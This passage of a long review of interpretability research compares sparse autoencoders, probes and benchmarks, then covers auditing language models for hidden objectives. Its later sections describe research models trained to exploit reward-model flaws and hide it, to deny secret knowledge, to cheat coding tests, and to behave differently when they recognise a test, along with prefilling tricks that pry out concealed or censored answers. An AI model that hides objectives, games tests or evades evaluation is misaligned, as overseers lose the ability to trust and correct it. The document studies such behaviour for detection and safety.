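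The argument assumes that ambitious methods are harder to fool, which nobody has shown. It also assumes there is enough time to develop them. Its author counted a line of research as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI systems. The bracket circuit is an encouraging start by that standard, but someone who expects dangerous systems within three years would reasonably see it as a distraction.

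### Amodei's deadline

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei tried to address this difficulty. He bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI within five to ten years, but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those estimates, the powerful systems would arrive at least three years before the diagnostic tools. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability that could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Detecting problems doesn't require the full understanding Gao described, just as a doctor can find a tumour without knowing how every cell works.

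Amodei acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3% of the total. He also asked what anybody would do with a complete list of features and circuits, and said there was still a gap between theory and practical value. He proposed export controls on advanced chips partly to gain time, but expected them to provide only a one- or two-year lead.

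Amodei told university researchers and scientists in other fields, particularly neuroscience, that this was an ideal time to join the field, because recent results had opened many directions and much of the work didn't need large computers. Three months later, Nanda was telling people with no strong preference to choose a more neglected area. They disagreed more about what another person could add to the science than about its current state. Amodei's case for joining is persuasive only if more researchers would bring the scan forward by years, and he didn't estimate how much time they would save. His short timelines also strengthen the argument for simpler methods that already work, since a company can use a probe or read a model's reasoning today.

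### The charge that pragmatic work fails twice

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, from 2026, reverses the critics' argument. It describes two scoreboards, one for whether researchers have learned something real about a model and one for whether a chosen measure of safety has improved. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to use both, but the post predicts that the second will dominate because an improved score is easier to recognise than an insight. Researchers would then do the extra work of dealing with a model's internals, be outperformed by simpler methods that don't require it, and drop any project that teaches them something without raising a score.

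Its main example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic announced in May 2026. Anthropic trained Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary text. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't tell which part of an activation had led to a given explanation, and that the text might describe things that weren't in the activation. The post concludes that the method doesn't provide understanding and might also fail as a safety tool, because a monitor could report that a model was thinking about being tested when it wasn't.

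The first half of this fairly describes a method that replaces one black box with another, but the second half is only a possibility. A monitor that sometimes makes things up can still be useful if people check its reports, as they would a human informant's. The post doesn't measure how often the method is wrong or whether a simpler one does better.

The general charge also depends on the assumption that a score can't measure understanding. DeepMind's team accepts a surprising, testable prediction as a task. Gao and colleagues made such a prediction when they used their understanding of a mechanism to predict the failure on long lists, and they also learned something new about ordinary models from it. A sceptic could fairly add that anyone who had thought to test longer lists would have found the same mistake without examining the model's internals.

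## Whether benchmark scores show which methods work

In 2023 Casper argued that benchmarks would give interpretability a shared target and expose weak methods early. His own tests used image networks, but since 2024 researchers have built several benchmarks for language models. Their results suggest that earlier benchmarks could have shown that sparse autoencoders were worse than simple methods at detecting or adding a concept that researchers had already named. They would have been much less useful for identifying the best sparse autoencoder, and they provide little evidence of how well a method reveals things nobody was looking for.

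### Moving Paris to Japan

A language model knows several separate facts about Paris, such as that it is in France and that people there speak French. If researchers have really found where the model represents the country, they should be able to change the country without changing the language. Jing Huang and colleagues built *RAVEL* (2024) on this idea. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adapted the test for sparse autoencoders:

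1. They run the model on sentences about Paris and Tokyo, and use the autoencoder to rewrite its activations for each city's name as features.
2. They train a mask that selects which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris.
3. They turn the edited features back into activations, put these into the model, and let it complete sentences about Paris.

The autoencoder scores well if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The score averages two numbers, one for making the intended change and one for leaving the other facts unchanged. The correct answers are easy to get because anyone can look up facts about cities.

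Huang and colleagues compared five families of methods on Llama 2 7B, and a version of distributed alignment search scored highest. This method uses examples of what should happen when a concept changes to learn which part of a model's activations represents that concept. Researchers therefore have to choose the concept in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without such examples.

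*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) extended this kind of test to four tasks and five models. In one half of the benchmark, researchers intervene on what a method identified as the concept and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should. Distributed alignment search again performed best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's own neurons, a poor result for a method that people adopted because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated things.

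The other half compares methods for finding circuits. Each method produces circuits of several sizes and is scored on how faithfully they reproduce the model's behaviour across those sizes, so a method scores well if it can preserve the behaviour with few components. The best methods either estimated how much each component contributes to the output or learned which components to leave out. The score compares each circuit with the model's own behaviour, so it can be calculated without knowing the true circuit. A high score therefore shows that the circuits are sufficient to reproduce the behaviour, but not that anyone understands them.

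The benchmark soon attracted better entries. According to the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants found better circuits by combining several methods and discarding components whose contribution was unstable. They also located concepts more successfully with non-linear tools. This supports Casper's claim that a shared target speeds up progress, at least toward that target. It's less clear that the non-linear tools reveal more about the model, since a sufficiently flexible tool might do some of the computation itself.

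### Adding baseball to a poem

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make a model mention a chosen concept, such as baseball, in everything it writes. The methods included prompting, further training, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. The paper also used synthetic examples to compare methods for detecting whether a text contains a concept.

For steering, the model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, while the method under test tries to insert the concept. A second language model then rates the response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluent English ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

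$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A response that only repeats the word "baseball" scores zero because it doesn't follow the instruction.

Prompting was the most effective way to steer a model, and sparse autoencoders performed worse than even simple methods that change activations. A developer who can name a concept can ask the model for it. The comparison does favor prompting unfairly, since developers train chat models to follow instructions, but users benefit from the same training when they ask for, say, a poem about baseball.

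In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that this comparison had underrated sparse autoencoders because it relied on features that language models had labelled poorly. They instead matched features to the tags that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and kept only the best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all of them. On several forums, the selected features scored about as well as Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute, but still did worse than prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the old labels, the scores were about as low as in the earlier comparison.

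This is good evidence that the original test partly measured the quality of the labels. But the comparison with LoRA is weak, because the LoRA score came from a different set of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags, perhaps because they were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept the best matches, so they showed how well a sparse autoencoder's best features work. A developer also needs to know whether the autoencoder has a good feature for the concept they care about.

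They also had doubts about the judge. It sometimes gave a zero for the concept when the text was clearly about the right topic. In a small trial with Danish students, people rated some responses more generously than a language model did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

### How a stronger rival changed the result

Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection much more widely. They collected 113 datasets, each with known answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had been on a front page, whether a sentence was grammatical, or whether a tweet expressed happiness. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and one kind on features from sparse autoencoders.

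Researchers who try many autoencoders and report whichever does best on the test questions will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, then measured that method's score on the test data. They did this once with sparse autoencoders among the options and once without, to see whether including them improved the scores. They called this the "quiver of arrows", comparing the added method to an extra arrow an archer can choose.

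"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tested whether adding probes based on sparse autoencoder features to a set of ordinary probing methods improved results on 113 datasets. With plenty of training data, the added probe was chosen for 14 of the datasets, but the average score fell slightly. The researchers had expected sparse autoencoders to help more in difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one answer much rarer than the other. Sparse autoencoders did not improve the average score in either case. When they corrupted up to half of the labels, an ordinary probe still did at least as well as one based on sparse autoencoder features.

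They also tried eight datasets in which the test examples differed from the training examples, and the ordinary probe usually did better. On one task, recognising the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was too general. Google DeepMind's team saw the same weakness on unfamiliar harmful prompts.

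These results disagreed with an earlier report from Anthropic, in which probes on sparse autoencoder features did slightly better than ordinary ones. Anthropic had used a single dataset, so it may have picked one of the few where features win. Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the baselines, and ended up with three different answers to the same question:

| What the probes could use | How often sparse autoencoders won |
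|---|---|
| Both kinds saw only the last piece of text | 2.2% |
| Sparse autoencoders saw the whole prompt, ordinary probes only the last piece | 19.6% |
| Both kinds could use the whole prompt | 8.7% |

In the second comparison, the researchers counted a feature as active if it was active anywhere in the prompt, which makes it easier to detect something mentioned near the beginning. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that sparse autoencoders won about one time in five. In the third, they gave the ordinary method a probe that learns which parts of the prompt to focus on, and more than half of the sparse autoencoders' advantage disappeared.

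Marks warned that the best alternative may be one that researchers don't know about. Even a benchmark with the right answers can rank methods wrongly if nobody has put much work into the rival methods. Kantamneni and colleagues admitted that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a model's true features might give a probe only a slight advantage.

### Better reconstruction without better detection

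In 2024 most new sparse autoencoder designs aimed for more accurate reconstruction with a given number of active features, the measure that Google DeepMind's team later regretted relying on. To test whether improvements carried over to anything else, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and compared them on eight measures. These included whether a single feature corresponded to a labelled concept, whether a language model could use a feature's description to predict when it would be active, and whether the researchers could remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without damaging the rest of its knowledge.

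The table lists the designs by date. The last column is their order on reconstruction when fewer than 100 features were active at once.

| Design | Published | Rank on reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (updated version) | April 2024 | 7 |
| Gated | May 2024 | 4 |
| TopK | June 2024 | 2 |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | 3 |
| BatchTopK | July 2024 | 1 |
| P-annealing | July 2024 | 6 |
| Matryoshka | December 2024 | 5 |

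The best design available in April was at the bottom of this ranking, and the best available in July was at the top. If reconstruction measured how well an autoencoder captures a model's concepts, BatchTopK's features should make clearly better detectors than ReLU's. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this using autoencoders from the same project. For each of the project's seven designs, and for the original ReLU version of October 2023, they gave a probe 16 features and ran it on their datasets. The newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend wasn't statistically significant, and the improvement was much smaller than the variation in scores.

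Eight designs are too few to rule out a small gain, and there were hints of one in the harder conditions. But someone who wanted a better detector would have gained little from months of progress on reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues even found that ReLU, the worst at reconstruction, produced the best single-feature detectors when more than 200 features were active, which is more than people normally use.

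The Matryoshka design, which learns concepts at several levels of detail at once, shows the opposite. It ranked only fifth at reconstruction, so a researcher who judged designs by that alone would have rejected it, but with the usual number of active features it did best on five of the eight measures. One of these tests for absorption, a fault in which, for example, a feature that seems to detect words beginning with S responds to 95% of them but not to an arbitrary 5%, because other features respond to those instead.

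Most of these measures compare autoencoders with each other. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that other methods did better than autoencoders on several tasks, but kept those tasks because they covered different abilities. Their benchmark was better suited to helping a newcomer choose an autoencoder than to helping them decide whether to use one.

### A score that penalised the right answer

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that some of the measures meant to replace reconstruction were themselves faulty. He had helped create the benchmark he was criticising. He tested its measures on artificial activations built from 16,384 features, so he knew every feature and when it was active. He trained 35 sparse autoencoders with room for 4,096 features each. For comparison, he built a perfect one, which contained the 4,096 most common true features and activated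 them exactly when it should.

One of the measures, spurious correlation removal, is based on Marks's SHIFT experiment. It scores an autoencoder by how much of a classifier's bias disappears when researchers delete the features most closely associated with that bias. At the standard setting of ten deleted features, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin deleted 50 or more, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores.

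When researchers deleted 500 features in tests on a real model, scores on this measure and a related one fell as the autoencoder's training continued. Taken at face value, that would mean an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends that people stop using both measures. His finding also weakens part of the case for Matryoshka, because spurious correlation removal was one of the two measures on which Karvonen and colleagues saw its clearest advantage. The other was absorption, which Chanin didn't audit.

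Several other measures had too much random variation to separate similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka three times each, with different random starting points. On many measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds. Only seven of the 34 scores could distinguish the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Most of the scores precise enough to help researchers make small improvements therefore have doubtful practical relevance.

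The most reliable of the practical measures was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, whereas the benchmark's original version of the same test used only five. But even a good detection test can't show which autoencoder's features are closer to the true ones when nearly all autoencoders score close to 100%. On the artificial data, almost every autoencoder could identify single features with over 99% accuracy, while the average similarity between an autoencoder's features and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 would be perfect.

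Chanin's artificial features may not resemble those of a real language model, and most of his experiments on real activations used one model. But a measure that penalises a perfect answer in a simple case, where the answer is known, needs a very good defence before anyone trusts it in a complicated one. Chanin also notes that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on several popular tests, which is another reason for caution.

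### Why interpretability has no ImageNet

Some researchers think comparing interpretability with other kinds of machine learning is misleading. Someone building an image classifier can reason sloppily and still make progress, because a public accuracy score quickly shows which ideas don't work. On this view, interpretability researchers who copy those fast, informal habits need to design their own checks against fooling themselves, because no score measures whether people understand a network.

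Researchers applied neuroscience's standard tools to the 6502, an old microprocessor whose design is completely known. They deleted parts, looked for what each part responded to, and searched for simple patterns in the chip's activity. The results looked reasonable but did not explain how the chip works.

A co-creator of InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to follow known circuits, suggested testing interpretability methods in the same way, on networks whose workings are known. As Casper's formula showed, though, it is hard to train a network realistically and also know exactly what it learned. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore encouraging, but people can't assume that raising the score will improve understanding.

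Researchers are still trying to reduce this conflict. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces 35 language models that process ordinary text but are designed to make their internal units readable, so that other methods can be tested on them. The paper nonetheless calls the lack of reliable ground truth a persistent bottleneck for the field.

This is a strong argument against relying on one leaderboard, but a weak one against benchmarks in general. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Batson and many colleagues, including Casper and Nanda, treat benchmarks as one of several ways to test an explanation. Researchers can also use an explanation to predict when part of a network will be active, to construct an input that makes the network fail, or to build a simple replacement for the part. Sharkey and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have too often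 treated hypotheses as conclusions. Their highest standard is a fair comparison with other methods on a real task that wasn't chosen to suit the new method. They warn that without such comparisons the field may favour methods that work only in the best case, which was one of Casper's original complaints.

### Finding what nobody has named

All the tests of detection and steering so far begin with a concept that somebody has already chosen. To train a probe for harmful requests, people must first think to look for them and collect examples. Wu and colleagues recognised that their benchmark gave supervised methods this advantage. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without labelled examples, so it might reveal a concept that nobody would have made a dataset for.

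Models sometimes work in ways people don't expect. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. People would add and carry, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only after examining the network's internal computations. A probe trained to detect carried digits would have missed the method, and researchers had no reason to train one to detect waves.

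Kantamneni and colleagues looked for smaller discoveries of this kind in their own datasets. In one, a probe had to distinguish text by people from text by ChatGPT. The sparse autoencoder feature that did this best responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the AI-written samples were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature's output often differed from the labels. The researchers checked and found that many sentences labelled as grammatical were ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the result of a vote among three language models differed from the label 25% of the time.

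They then found that an ordinary probe could have led them to both problems. For the full stops, they ran it over 2.8 million pieces of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. This shows that sparse autoencoders weren't necessary, but not that the probe was better at detecting the problems, because in both cases the researchers already knew what to look for from the sparse autoencoder feature. The feature was also considerably better than the probe at classifying the mislabelled sentences, though the two were about equally accurate overall.

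The researchers thought a dictionary had two advantages. It can separate several independent patterns in the same data, whereas a probe gives only one overall direction, and people can already look up descriptions of many features online. Neither advantage would show up in an ordinary accuracy score. But two discoveries in datasets that the researchers chose to examine are weak evidence that dictionaries are generally better for exploring. Nobody counted how many hours people spent on features that led to no discovery, or gave another team the same amount of time with only simple tools.

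A fair test of discovery would have to ask people to find something without telling them what kind of thing it is. Casper's secret triggers came close, but entrants knew they were looking for a trigger. Auditing games get closer because the hidden property can be almost anything. Researchers can also compare how often people find it with and without a given tool.

### What an earlier benchmark would have changed

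The modern form of the sparse autoencoder dates from October 2023, but the large comparisons with simple methods did not appear until early 2025. Most of that work could have been done earlier, since probes, prompts and labelled datasets all existed when sparse autoencoders became popular, and suitable autoencoders for larger public models were available by the second half of 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues could name only two earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders had failed to help on a practical task. If a few newcomers had run such comparisons on the first available models, the field would probably have learned sooner that sparse autoencoders were a poor choice for detecting known concepts.

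It is less certain whether people would have changed course. In one of those earlier studies, both from 2024, sparse autoencoder features were worse than neurons at separating facts about geography, and in the other they were worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons. Work on new designs continued anyway. Google DeepMind's team changed its priorities only when its own experiment and several others supported the same conclusion, so one early benchmark might have had little effect, though results from a dozen unrelated tasks with strong baselines would have been much harder to dismiss.

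The value of a new benchmark would also have depended on what it measured. Throughout 2024, the field had a leaderboard that rewarded reconstruction. A newcomer who added another score of that kind, or one like spurious correlation removal, could have led even more people to pursue small improvements that meant nothing. The results therefore support Casper's call for benchmarks mainly in Marks's version, where the goal doesn't mention interpretability and people seriously try to reach it without interpretability. They don't show that every benchmark would have been a better project than exploring a circuit.

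The benchmark scores also leave most questions about circuits open. Most of the negative results concern sparse autoencoders, which almost no newcomers used before late 2023. Mueller and colleagues compared circuit-finding methods only with one another. A student who had spent 2022 tracing attention heads by hand would therefore learn from their scores how to find a circuit faster, but not whether it was worth finding.

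## Whether looking inside a model helps to find hidden objectives

A developer who suspects that a model has a hidden objective doesn't know which concept to look for, so most benchmarks provide little evidence about how to find it. Critics often named finding hidden objectives as the test that interpretability should have to pass. A model may refuse to disclose its objective, but it must represent the objective internally to act on it. Since 2025, researchers have compared methods that use a model's internals with black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs. The black-box methods have performed better in most direct comparisons, but not all.

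### A model that exploited its scorer

The best-known experiment is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Sam Marks and colleagues published in 2025. They built a model that secretly tried to please its reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the model acquired this objective:

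1. The researchers wrote documents about an academic paper that doesn't exist, supposedly by a group at Oxford. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models are said to share, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. They included these documents in the text from which the model learned.
3. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

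An auditor who asks for an omelette recipe may notice that the model adds chocolate. It is much harder to discover that the model adds chocolate and leaves out medical advice for the same reason, which is that it knows about supposed flaws in reward models and exploits them.

*AuditBench* reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in the earlier work on this model depended crucially on access to its training data, so the result may not be a success for interpretability, even though researchers used sparse autoencoders among other tools. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) notes that Marks and colleagues also recovered partial hints of the objective with a black-box method, in which they wrote the beginning of the model's answer for it.

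### Searching the data instead of the model

Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same model to AI agents instead of human teams. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the fake documents. They failed with one trained on text without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the first autoencoder had worked mainly as a complicated search engine. People often interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and here some of those texts described the secret.

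Their own experiment strengthens this worry. Agents that could search the text from the first stage of training often typed something like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search the data from every stage did worse, apparently because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and mostly looked there.

A developer owns the training data and has good reason to search it, so a fair comparison should include an ordinary text search. However, the search worked so well because the researchers had planted documents that almost stated the answer. If a model acquired a bad objective by accident, there might be no such document to find. The three teams' success therefore shows that people can audit a model when its training data contains a good clue, but not how much they could learn from the model alone.

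### Putting words in the model's mouth

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of model to use certain knowledge while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, as in the game Taboo. Another followed an instruction, such as to answer in Polish, hidden in an encoded part of the prompt. The third gave advice suited to a user of one gender but claimed not to know the user's gender.

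A small language model acted as the auditor. It received one answer from the secret-keeping model, along with the output of one method, and had to guess the secret. The two most successful black-box methods both used unfinished text:

- In *prefilling*, the researchers write the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there.
- In *user persona sampling*, they have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The idea, which came from Marks and colleagues, is that a model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may not keep it when it is writing as somebody else.

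The internal methods included the logit lens, which shows what word a model would predict if its computation stopped at a middle layer. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, and scored each feature $f$ by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is how active the feature is on average in the chosen part of the prompt and $d_f$ is how often it is active in general. A feature that is active in one position out of 1,000 therefore gets three times the weight of an equally strong one that is active in one out of 10. This keeps common, uninformative features from filling the list.

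When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling and user persona sampling let the auditor guess the hidden instruction and the user's gender correctly more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped in these two cases, but less. No method worked well on the secret word.

Cywiński and colleagues had a good explanation for why the internal methods did worse. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations may not contain the secret. The model did need the secret to answer ordinary questions, and there, information from the internals improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. Prefilling avoids the problem by starting the model's response so that the secret is the most natural thing to write next. Prefilling can also be combined with internal methods. It was notably more successful at revealing the secret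 word when the researchers added random noise to the model's activations, or when they asked for the word in another language.

In an earlier draft of the study, the internal methods looked much better on the secret word. The researchers had trained those models only on conversations related to the secret, which left the kind of traces in the activations that Minder and colleagues describe. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, they found that most of the methods' advantage had come from this narrow training.

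The study doesn't show that auditors need any of these methods. Each auditor saw a single answer, and the researchers admitted that a person or a capable model might uncover the secrets just through a longer conversation. Prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer, also isn't available to everyone. *Spilling the Beans* used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and only Anthropic's interface allowed it.

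Prefilling has also worked on secrets that no safety researcher planted. *Spilling the Beans* cites earlier work that used prefilling to make DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, talk about political topics it had been trained to avoid. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) extends this kind of test. For example, it turned a question about how human rights groups have described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees into the beginning of a statement and let the model finish it. Censored models are a more realistic test than a word game, and the right answers are public.

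### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* is the broadest comparison so far. It used 56 models, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success.

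The agent could always chat with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with chat alone and with one additional tool. In the "helper" versions, another language model wrote many varied prompts for the tool and returned all the results.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
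| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automatic testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text that isn't formatted as a conversation. This worked especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, perhaps because it resembles their training.

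The five internal tools were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (which describe activations in words) and two kinds of steering vector. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and received the milder training against confession. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the same group. On models with the stronger training against confession, the internal tools made the agent slightly worse on average. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

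But an internal tool made a large difference in some cases, which the averages don't show. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded 8 times, because it could see features related to AI governance and work out what to ask about. With activation oracles it succeeded 14 times. Prefilling and text completion with a helper each succeeded 15 times, so an auditor didn't need the internals even in this case.

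The helper makes this comparison somewhat unfair. It wrote varied prompts for the black-box tools, and the agent could tell it what to focus on. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracles used 50 generic prompts. Without the helper, the black-box tools were no better than conversation. An internal tool might also do better if a helper chose inputs that made the model use its hidden behaviour, since Cywiński and colleagues found that this is when the internals are informative.

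Some of the failures were the agent's fault. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never tested for this kind of cheating. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. A more capable auditor might use the same evidence better.

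On the hardest models, which had learned from transcripts and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Prefilling and similar methods may therefore be reliable mainly against models that don't hide things very well. *AuditBench* also cites a 2025 exercise in which auditors with only black-box access failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. These results give little reason to trust either kind of method on a model that hides its objective skilfully.

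### Translating activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether that model thinks it is being tested. Researchers have to train it on cases where they already know the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders, which don't need known answers.

Each of these autoencoders consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to recreate the activation. Training improves both copies by reducing the difference between the original and the reconstruction. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

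$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers tested the method on the model with the secret interest in reward models. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to work out that the model had learned that its habits exploited flaws in reward models. The agent could do this with a natural language autoencoder and ordinary conversation, without access to the training data. The autoencoder hadn't been trained on the fake documents either. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found an explanation of the model's activations that described this as a known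 bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text didn't reliably help.

This is the clearest case so far in which an internal method found a hidden objective that the alternatives tended to miss. Subhash Kantamneni, who had earlier shown that sparse autoencoders rarely beat ordinary probes, was one of the lead researchers. The result still calls for caution, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the model trained on text about the Oxford study. Its mentions of the study may therefore come from its own weights instead of the activation. This matters to anyone who wants to know what information was active in the model while it wrote the recipe, though not to an auditor who only wants the answer.

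The team also chose which layer to examine partly because earlier work had found a relevant feature there. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer often included the model's individual biases but not the connection with reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When agents could search the first-stage training text, the autoencoder gave them no further advantage.

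### Whether the explanations are invented

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents its method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", but the training rewards text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true. Google DeepMind's team had come to regret judging sparse autoencoders by a similar measure.

Some of the explanations are false. For example, the verbaliser wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common but usually related to the text's subject. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more likely to be true. The researchers recommend reading the explanations for recurring themes and then checking any conclusion with another method.

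This advice is only partly reassuring, because the researchers could check these claims against the text, whereas nobody can check in the same way whether a model was planning to deceive someone. A verbaliser that is usually right about a document's theme may or may not be equally good at describing intentions.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) criticizes the training target itself and the effects of other people relying on the explanations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a version of this concern in 40 conversations. A monitoring model ranked the true account of an activation above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent accounts in which the researchers had made one, two or four claims false, the model ranked the true account higher only 56% to 64% of the time, and guessing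 would give 50%.

This pattern arises because a description can contain several errors and still let the reconstructor tell an activation apart from others, which it must do to recreate the activation. Similarly, a witness's description might pick out the right person from a crowd but get the colour of their coat wrong. For an auditor, though, the wrong detail might be the one that matters, such as whether the model meant to break a rule or merely noticed that it had.

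Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same as their explanations became more informative. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. Chen proposes rewarding an explanation for describing the whole range of activations that would fit it, instead of leading to one best guess. In tests on three families of models, this kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

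*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) develops some extensions to the method that reduce the number of false claims and others that let it use activations from several layers and positions. Its tests are closer to an auditor's job and include recognising that a hint misled a model and catching a model that has silently made something up. Scores on every test improved early in training, but scores on some of the auditing tests fell if training went on too long. A developer therefore can't just train until the reconstruction is as accurate as possible.

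Activation oracles have a related weakness, because the question can suggest an answer. In a case about getting past electronic locks, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle why a model had answered as it did, and it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Simple changes in a question's wording could also raise or lower an oracle's score by 10%. A natural language autoencoder doesn't receive a question, so its mention of deception is somewhat better evidence than an oracle's agreement that deception is present.

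### Models that recognise a test

Internal methods have been more useful for a different hidden property, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team used a steering vector to suppress this representation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's measured misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%, although the vector itself may have caused some of the increase. Features from a sparse autoencoder worked no better than this simple vector. Still, the team would have seen only the 0% rate if it had just read the model's answers in the original tests.

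Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used natural language autoencoders to look for the same suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random points from each of the model's responses and counted the response as suspicious if the explanation at any of them indicated awareness of a test. This rule makes false alarms a serious concern. If one explanation in 1,000 were wrongly marked and the errors were independent, about 5% of responses would be counted as suspicious by mistake:

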